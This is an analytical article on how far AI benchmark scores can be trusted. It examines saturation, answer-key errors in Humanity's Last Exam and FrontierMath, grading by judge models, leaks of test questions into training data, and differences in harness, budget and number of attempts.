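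The index also doesn't measure what secrecy is meant to achieve. Test builders hide questions so that a model cannot score well by having seen the answers, and a private test can prevent this perfectly and still saturate because models have improved. Scores on FrontierMath, for example, rose steeply although nearly all its problems are private. OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems, but that cannot explain the 87% score on Tiers 1–3, which came from an Anthropic model. Secrecy is still worthwhile if it makes the scores more trustworthy, even if it doesn't delay saturation.

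The finding about answer format has stronger numerical support, and the two groups did not differ significantly in age. A test builder who replaces multiple choice with written answers shouldn't expect that change alone to help the test separate the best models for longer. Written answers may still be useful for other reasons, such as removing points for guessing.

The effect of a benchmark's age is harder to assess. The share of saturated benchmarks was about 12 percentage points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, which could easily be chance. Even if all 60 benchmarks had been split evenly between those two groups, the standard error of the difference would have been about 13 points. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the trend isn't statistically significant, but elsewhere in the paper they call age a strong predictor. They base this partly on a joint statistical model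 in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model accounts for about 88% of the variation in S, but a model with so many predictors can fit 60 benchmarks closely without predicting new ones well.

The formula includes test size, so it guarantees some link between large tests and low saturation. With the scores from the FrontierMath example (93.7% for the first model and 87.7% for the fifth), the formula would give these values for tests of other sizes.

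| Number of questions | S at the default α |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.89 |
| 285 | 0.70 |
| 2,500 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 |

Using more questions is good advice, because larger tests measure small differences more precisely. But the correlation in the study is poor evidence for that advice, since the correlation would appear even if large and small tests had the same spread of scores.

The case for expert-written questions is more promising, but the crowdsourced tests were older on average, which complicates this comparison too. One of the expert-written tests that Akhtar and colleagues found unsaturated is ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzles. Their slides use its first version as an example of how a breakthrough in model design can end a period of stagnation. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, so expert design may delay saturation but doesn't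 prevent it.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing the questions regularly, but two of their own examples, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench (a programming test), add new questions over time and still had high S values of 0.99 and 0.77. New questions help against leaks, but they won't separate the leading models unless they are harder than the old ones or there are more of them.

### Mastery of a task or loss of resolution

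A high S on its own doesn't show that progress on a test has ended. In Akhtar and colleagues' data for GPQA Diamond, the top five models score between 82.9% and 87.7%, which makes S about 0.80. (They list 564 questions. With the correct number, 198, S is 0.88.) The test could not reliably separate those five models, even by the ordinary standard error. Scores had stagnated, but they rose again when better models arrived. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.5%, well above the earlier group.

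Saturation indicates mastery when the test is valid, measures a clearly defined ability, and has a true ceiling that the best models are near. The remaining failures need checking because some may come from wrong answer keys. Models that keep failing the same sound questions share a weakness, while models that each fail different questions from one run to the next can do the task but not reliably.

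Pooling many runs helps tell these cases apart, because it shows which questions no model has solved. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, all available models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI guessed that even with unlimited reruns, these models would solve less than 70%, and 32 runs of GPT-5 alone suggested a limit below 50% for that model. These estimates applied to the models of the time and did not set a ceiling for the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87%, although on a version with many corrected problems.

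FrontierMath Tier 4 is nearer to mastery. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem, so AI models have now solved every problem in the tier at least once. These pooled results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" the tier, in the everyday sense of the word. Tier 4 is also too small to separate strong models well. Astra answered 40 of the 41 problems correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 36, a difference of only 1.7 ordinary standard errors.

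Models that one test cannot separate may still differ on others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order depends on the subject. Astra has a record mathematics score of 170 but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Harder questions can also restore large differences, at least between strong and weak systems. First Proof (2026) published results for the third batch of research proofs in October. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, and the one built on an open-weight model solved none.

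Even true mastery of a test shows only that a model can do the kind of task the test contains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

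## Checking the answer key for errors

A model can lose the mark for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, the question leaves out a necessary condition, or the program that compares the answer with the key makes a mistake. In audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, two of the hardest benchmarks, estimates of the share of faulty questions range from 15% to 42%.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

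Suppose a share f of a test's items are flawed, and a model solves a share s of the sound items but never gets credit for a flawed one. Its score is s(1 − f), and the highest possible score is 1 − f. If f is 20%, a model that solves 90% of the sound items scores 72%, and one that solves 60% scores 48%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, but the order stays the same. In practice, models get credit for some flawed items, for example by making the same mistake as the question's author, so the true ceiling is usually a little higher than 1 − f.

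Careful authors might get 5% of their questions wrong. If they then keep only the questions that current models fail, the share of flawed questions rises, because a model that answers a flawed question correctly appears to fail it. Out of 1,000 draft questions, 50 would be flawed and 950 sound. Models that solve 80% of the sound ones leave 190 of them, so the final test has 240 questions and 21% are flawed. Models that solve 95% of the sound ones leave only about 48, and 51% of the final test is flawed. In general, the flawed share after filtering is

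f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

| Share of sound drafts that models solve | Flawed share of the final test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The question writers are equally careful in every row. Filtering against stronger models produces a test that looks harder but has a worse answer key, unless someone rechecks the questions afterwards. The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key. If they match one in five wrong keys, the 21% falls to 17% and the 51% to 46%.

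The same formula applies to the failures that remain on a saturated test, even if nobody filtered its questions. If 5% of the questions are flawed and a model solves 95% of the sound ones, about half of its answers marked wrong are correct.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was limited to questions that leading models had failed. Expert reviewers then rated the questions, but they did not have to verify the question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers ran a bug bounty to find remaining errors.

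In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent, Crow, and independent experts compared the official answers with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature supported about half of the answers and contradicted about 30%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's more exact figure for contradicted answers, 29 ± 3.7%, or about 93 questions. That margin doesn't include the main uncertainty, whether other experts would judge the same answers to be wrong.

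FutureHouse's evidence is stronger for some examples than for others. One question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour and cites a United States Pharmacopeia standard. FutureHouse read the standard as applying that limit to vials, not ampules, and an independent expert agreed that an ampule should be used immediately. FutureHouse also found a presentation on a California government website that could have misled the question's author.

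The other question asks which of several foods adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on", and the key gives nectar. FutureHouse found reports of related insects eating nectar, and a study of stomach contents that identified aphids and occasionally pollen, but nothing about snakeflies and nectar. This is a weaker case against the key, because the question asks only whether such a record exists, and the question writer's explanation mentions several papers that FutureHouse may have missed. Some of the answers that FutureHouse counted as contradicted may therefore be right.

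Phan and colleagues responded with their own check and added the results to their paper in September 2025. Their experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and on 15.4% of questions across the whole exam. The team described these figures as rates of expert disagreement, not error rates, and said such disagreement is common on complex health topics.

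Most of the difference between 29% and 18% comes from the rule for counting a question as disputed. Phan and colleagues required more than one dissenting expert. Requiring only one, which they consider closer to FutureHouse's method, would have raised their figure from 18% to 25%. The remaining four points could come from chance, from Crow's literature searches, or from the health questions, which FutureHouse did not audit as a separate group.

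The counting rule matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 15% of a test's keys are wrong, and each reviewer catches 90% of the wrong keys but also objects to 10% of the right ones. One reviewer alone would dispute 22% of the questions, while two independent reviewers would both dispute 13%. The true rate lies between these figures, so an audit should report its counting rule along with its result.

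A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts assessed each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions without changes. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and a further expert review chose one version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, many of them in fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers could not determine the right answer.

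Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so these counts do not mean that 73% of the exam was wrong. Others corrected plain mistakes. One was in a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The original answer was that the rate would be less than 1 because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. In theory the rate is exactly 1, since the two models assign the same probability to every piece of text.

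Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. In the table, "changed questions" are those whose wording or answer they revised.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
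| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Dividing a model's gain on all questions by its gain on the changed ones gives the approximate share of questions that changed. This share is 26% for all four models, which is close to FutureHouse's 29% even though the methods and range of subjects differed.

The results also fit the selection effect. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions but only about 24% on the rest, which would be expected if many flawed questions had passed the filter because of their flaws rather than their difficulty. A less favourable explanation is that the reviewers saw the models' answers while deciding what was correct and sometimes leaned towards them. Both effects may have contributed. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the audit, but its model gained 8.2 points, no more than its competitors typically gained.

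These audits suggest that recent scores on the original exam are closer to the highest achievable score than they appear. If the overall disagreement rate of 15.4% is a fair estimate of the share of flawed questions, the highest achievable score is about 85%, and Claude Fable 5.1's 65% with tools is about 20 points below it rather than 35. The gap could be closer to 10 points if most of the 26% of questions that Zhai and colleagues changed were impossible to get right as originally published.

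### The revision of FrontierMath

Checking a FrontierMath problem can take an expert nearly as long as solving it, often hours or days. Early estimates of the benchmark's error rate were low. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a faulty checking program. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, an early second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers and six with missing assumptions.

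In May 2026, Epoch AI said on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
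| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the blogger abvx lists lost minus signs, counts off by one, and correct results copied wrongly into the checking code. abvx also writes that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of them. Final-answer questions are especially vulnerable to such slips, because one wrong sign at the end of a sound 20-page solution makes the key useless.

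The small size of the early review explains part of the difference between 7% and 42%. Two wrong answers in 35 problems are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 19%. If missing assumptions also count as errors, the total is eight in 35, or 23%, with a range from about 10% to 40%. The top of that range is still just below 42%, so the early reviewers probably missed some errors too.

If no flawed problem had ever earned credit, a perfect solver would have scored only about 60% on the original version of either part. Epoch AI had guessed that the models of 2025 could not exceed 70% even with unlimited reruns, and errors in the answer key were probably part of the reason for that limit.

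### Splitting a gain between the test and the model

When a model's score rises after a benchmark is revised, some of the gain comes from removing problems, some from correcting others, and some from chance differences between runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solved 19 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version and 32 of the 41 in the new one. The new score is similar to the 72.5% or so that abvx reports for GPT-5.5. The split below attributes as much of the gain as possible to the corrections.

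| Step | Problems solved | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 19 of 48 | 39.6% | |
| Remove seven problems, all unsolved | 19 of 41 | 46.3% | +6.8 |
| Add all 12 corrected problems | 31 of 41 | 75.6% | +29.3 |
| Add one problem that the revision did not change | 32 of 41 | 78.0% | +2.4 |

Even in this extreme case, the model must have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had failed before. If it solved only nine of the 12 corrected problems, it would need four such gains. An earlier model's results suggest how much reruns can vary. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but eight different problems in total, so four problems were solved in only one run. That implies that the totals of two runs would typically differ by about two problems, although these two were equal. One run used the web app and the other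 used Epoch AI's own software, so the variation was not all due to chance. A gain of one problem is well within this range, and a gain of four would be unusual but possible.

An evaluator who has the results for each problem can avoid most of this guesswork by comparing the two runs on only the unchanged problems. Any difference there must come from the model, its settings or chance. The evaluator can then count how many of the corrected problems the model solves.

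Epoch AI reports that all models scored higher on the new version but that their rankings stayed similar. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam also kept their order. This is consistent with the formula s(1 − f) if flawed items lower every model's score by the same proportion. A faulty key can therefore be good enough for choosing between two models but badly misleading about how much mathematics either can do. It also makes differences between models harder to detect, because fewer working items separate them. A trend line that joins scores from the old and new versions would show a jump in June 2026 even if no model had improved.

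### When the automatic judge is wrong

Many tests use an AI model, called a judge, to compare each response with the answer key, because the same answer can take many forms. The judge's mistakes have the same effect as errors in the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of error on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level math problems.

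A mathematician on the team read all the problems twice and edited 647 of them, or 14.6%. Many of these edits fixed formatting or supplied missing information, so the figure is not an error rate for the answers. The team also tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for ordinary automatic grading, including 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that depend on an image and 54 that ask for an estimate. For the proof problems, the answer key typically contains only a phrase such as "Yes, proven", so a judge has nothing to compare the argument with. The revised benchmark is called Omni-MATH-2.

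They then ran five models on the 4,181 remaining problems and had two judges grade the answers: Omni-Judge, a small model that the Omni-MATH team trained for grading, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The choice of judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro came first under GPT-5 mini but not under Omni-Judge. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored three of the models 7 to 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and the other two models 2 to 4 points higher. The ranking changed because these grading errors, unlike the FrontierMath errors, affected some models much more than others.

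The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8% of the total. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those where neither the problem nor its key was at fault, mostly because it did not recognise that two forms of an answer were equivalent. For example, one key gave the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, which GPT-5 had simplified to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two are equal, but Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer wrong because it contained a rounding function that the key did not.

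In 14 of the 100 cases, the fault was in the dataset. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. A better judge cannot fix such an error if it has to defer to the key.

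Comparing judges also doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. On 28 of the 61 problems that depend on an image, GPT-5 replied that the problem lacked the information needed to solve it, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that this was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's rules, but it got no credit because it did not match the exact value.

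### How to audit an answer key

An auditor should begin with a random sample of items, chosen without looking at how models did on them, because only this part of the audit gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If about 10% of items are flawed, a sample of 100 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and a sample of 400 gives about 3. At least two experts should solve each sampled item before seeing the key, because a plausible worked solution can lead a reader to accept a wrong answer. The auditor should also decide in advance how many objections make an item disputed and who settles disputes.

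Strong models can then search the rest of the test for suspect items at much lower cost. The most useful signal is several different models repeatedly giving the same answer when it differs from the key. A model's stated confidence can help too. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the revision. Much of its apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that the original key marked wrong. But models can make the same mistake, so even when they agree, an expert needs to check the item before changing the key.

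For each suspect item, the auditor checks the wording, the answer and the grading program separately, because each kind of fault needs a different remedy. If only the answer key or the program is wrong, the evaluator can regrade saved responses. If the wording is wrong, every model has to answer the corrected question, because its saved response addressed a different one. Several models correctly answered one public FrontierMath problem as written, but its author had meant to ask something else. The evaluator should drop an item from the score if nobody can repair it, and should at least label it as disputed if experts cannot settle it.

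Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how a sensible shortcut in correcting a benchmark can treat models unequally. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers. The other had faulty wording, and Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10% on the tier, so weaker models had no chance to gain the point. One problem in 48 is worth only about two percentage points, but using the same shortcut for dozens of corrections could widen the gap between strong and weak models.

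Checking only the questions that a model fails biases its corrected score upward. Consider a 200-question test with 20 wrong keys. A model correctly answers 144 of the 180 questions with correct keys. On the other 20, it gives the correct answer 16 times and the same wrong answer as the key four times. Its score is 148 out of 200, or 74%. An auditor who reviews only the answers marked wrong will find 16 of the wrong keys, and correcting them will raise the score to 82%. A complete audit would also find the four wrong keys that matched the model's mistakes, and the score would be 80%.

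The bias is worse if the auditor reviews only one model's failures and then uses the corrected key to compare that model with others. The corrections restore every mark the reviewed model lost to key errors, but they restore other models' marks only on items the reviewed model also failed. Auditors can reduce this bias by pooling suspect items from several developers' models and by checking a random sample of the answers marked correct.

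## Checking the conditions: leaked questions, tools, attempts and budgets

A score can mislead even when the answer key is correct. The model's training data may have included the questions, or the model may have found the answers online. Its developer may also have allowed it more tools, time or attempts than other models had. Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if these conditions match.

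### Leaks into training data

A test is contaminated when a model's training data contains its questions, their solutions or close variants. Developers train models on much of the public web, so they can include a published test by accident. A model that recalls the answers will score higher than it would on new questions of the same difficulty.

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four public base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, any answer options and the reference answer.

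Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. The other three models reproduced at most 5.1% of GSM8K and nothing from GPQA. None of the four reproduced a question from MATH-500, but they may still have seen some, since a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

The study then rescored the models with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This correction is too harsh to estimate ability, because the model could have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked. It got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. A fairer estimate of its uncontaminated score is therefore about 86%, or somewhat less if the method missed some leaks.

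### Fresh questions and rewritten copies

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer leaks from scores. One method is to compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions published after its training data ends. *MathArena* (2025) did this with mathematics contests. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME than their results on the 2025 contest would suggest, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher. New contests can also overlap with older material. A search found that eight of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME resembled problems already online.

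A lower score on fresh questions can have causes other than leaks of the older ones. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% on those from 2025. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on the older problems and every time on the new ones. The study attributes the lower score to the new problems being harder or less familiar, rather than to the model having memorised older answers. However, a model that remembers an answer may also finish sooner, so these results do not rule out a leak.

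Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on Olympiad problems from before its training cutoff, but only a fifth of the problems were newer. In some contests, the models did worse on the older problems.

OpenAI made a similar comparison after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that on a new version built from flaws less than three months old, Astra's score fell to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The drops may come partly from leaks and partly from the new flaws being harder to exploit.

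Another method is to rewrite old questions so that a memorised answer no longer fits. *VAR-MATH* (2025) made several variants of each problem from American school contests. The base model Qwen2.5-MATH-7B scored 38.5% lower on variants of problems from the 2023 AMC, even with partial credit for solving only some variants of a problem. Without partial credit, such a test also penalises inconsistency. A model that has memorised nothing and solves each of five variants 80% of the time would get all five right only 33% of the time.

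Testing a model on rewritten questions also cannot distinguish a leak from heavy practice on similar questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 83.8% on 89 programming tasks and 68.0% on modified versions, a drop that either could explain. The evidence for a leak is stronger on another programming test. On nine of its 63 tasks, the model's output included grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor.

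### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A third check uses a held-out set of questions that the developer has never had. If a model does much better on the questions its developer has than on equally hard held-out ones, a leak is likely. FrontierMath needs this check because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know the details.

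Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact terms of OpenAI's access to the benchmark's first version. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It didn't have the solutions to the other 53, but could in principle have worked them out itself. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld both the problems and the solutions for the other 20.

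| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. The model solved half of the problems that OpenAI had never had, which rules out the most serious possibility, that its overall score of 31% came from memorised solutions.

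These results do not rule out a smaller benefit from OpenAI's access. The comparison assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, but if they were, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. All three models did better on the held-out problems, which suggests that those problems are easier for models. This difference in difficulty could hide some advantage on the other 28. Splitting the scores of Anthropic's or Google's models in the same way would help test this, because neither company had access. If their models showed an even larger gap, then OpenAI's access probably helped its own models.

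A held-out set also cannot detect a benefit that raises scores on both the held-out problems and the ones the developer has. A developer with 28 of the problems could write similar ones for training, or choose the training method that raises the score most, and its model might then improve on the other 20 as well. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is consistent with no advantage and with one of more than 20 points.

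These doubts matter less for the newest Tier 4 scores. The June 2026 revision removed only seven problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem in the whole tier.

Running a private test can expose the questions, because the evaluator has to send them to the company whose servers run the model. For this reason, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks.

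### Tools, effort and token limits

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated tries and a budget. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In Epoch AI's harness for FrontierMath, a model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and use up to a million tokens per problem, counting input and output. After 660,000 tokens it has to submit an answer. If it submits nothing before the limit, it gets no points.

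Epoch AI's limit was a tenth as large until November 2025. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 exceeded the old limit on 3% of problems and scored 25%. With the larger limit, it never ran out and scored 29%. The problems that exceeded the old limit can explain at most three points of this four-point gain, so chance probably contributed too.

Differences in budget and harness probably explain most of an early dispute over the score of OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath. OpenAI reported that the model, with a Python tool and high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI got 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap if all 180 were carried over into the larger set, because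 solving 32% of them, or about 58, would give a score of 20% on the larger set even if the model solved none of the others. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that the model reasoned for far longer in OpenAI's run than ordinary users could make it, and used the time to catch its own mistakes.

Web search can be a legitimate tool or a source of leaks, depending on the test. FrontierMath's problems are private, so Epoch AI considers it fair for a model to look up papers. In Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis, ChatGPT Agent was the only model with web search, and it solved 14 problems that no other model had. Search can still change what a problem measures. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let the model skip much of the intended work.

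A model that can search the web can find the answers to public test questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web repeatedly while answering medical questions. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, an older public test.

The effect on newer tests is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 for which no suspicious site appeared in the search results, but those 77 may have been harder. The researchers detected an explicit answer in the retrieved pages for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. Web search raised the agent's score by more than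 nine points, so most of that gain probably came from ordinary research.

Minor settings affect scores more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that an open OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings. The test has 198 questions, so chance could explain that range. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

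Technical failures can also lower a score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the original Tier 4, but three of the 48 problems counted as wrong because the connection kept failing. If it had solved all three, its score would have been 25%. Developers' tables, in contrast, are often biased upward. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra lists each model's highest score at any effort level, and the best of several runs tends to be a lucky one. Averaging repeated runs at one setting, as Epoch AI does for most models on GPQA Diamond, avoids this bias.

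### Several attempts at each question

The usual headline score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the items. Pass@k, which credits an item if any of k attempts succeeds, can be much higher. If a model solves an item with probability p and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose two models each have a pass@1 of 30%. One always solves the same 30% of items and never solves the others, so its pass@10 is also 30%. The other has a 30% chance of solving any item on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 97%.

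The second model's 97% is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. Lean can check this for formal proofs. For a final-answer question with no answer key, the harness can take a majority vote by submitting the most common answer. Voting works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and six wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer will win a large enough vote. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, voting will almost always fail, and a single attempt would be more likely to succeed. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) tested majority voting by repeating three exam questions 20 times each, after the models' answers had varied between runs.

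GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs and eight different problems across both, for a pass@1 of 13% and a pass@2 of 17%. The number of attempts also matters when comparing versions of a model. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting had a pass@10 of 38% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing per answer, scored the same in one run.

### The forecast that models could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath

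In October 2025, Epoch AI forecast a 70% limit based on repeated attempts at the problems in Tiers 1–3. It ran GPT-5 on each of the 290 private problems 32 times.

| Number of runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before, so Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to level off below 50%. All models together had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add about 7 points, and guessed that the other models would add 6 more, which gave the limit of 70%. It assumed that about 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

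Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, well above this limit, partly because the forecast covered only the models of October 2025. But the explanation for the unsolved problems was also wrong, because far more than 10% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI now uses a 43% error rate for the original Tiers 1–3. If models could not earn credit on faulty problems, the highest possible score was 57%, the same as the share that models had already solved. The match is probably a coincidence, since models may have earned credit on some faulty problems, but faulty problems could still account for most of the 43% that no model had solved.

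More attempts could not have revealed the wrong answer key, because a model fails such a problem every time, just as it fails one that is far too hard. Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and it failed every time. Epoch AI also noted that a low chance of success can look like no chance. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

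The errors also make the progress since then look larger than it was. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original version. If the highest possible score was 57%, that is 88% of the maximum, close to Claude Fable 5's 87% on the corrected version. This rough adjustment suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro was already about as good as Fable 5.

New abilities did contribute, as the Tier 4 results show. Epoch AI had suggested separating gains in reliability, on problems that some model had already solved, from gains on problems that no model had solved. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once, and the best single score was 19%, or nine problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four new ones. Better reliability accounts for two problems of its six-problem lead over the old record, and the other four are problems no earlier model had solved.

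### Getting easy questions right every time

A user who relies on a model for routine work needs it to be right every time, which pass@k does not measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

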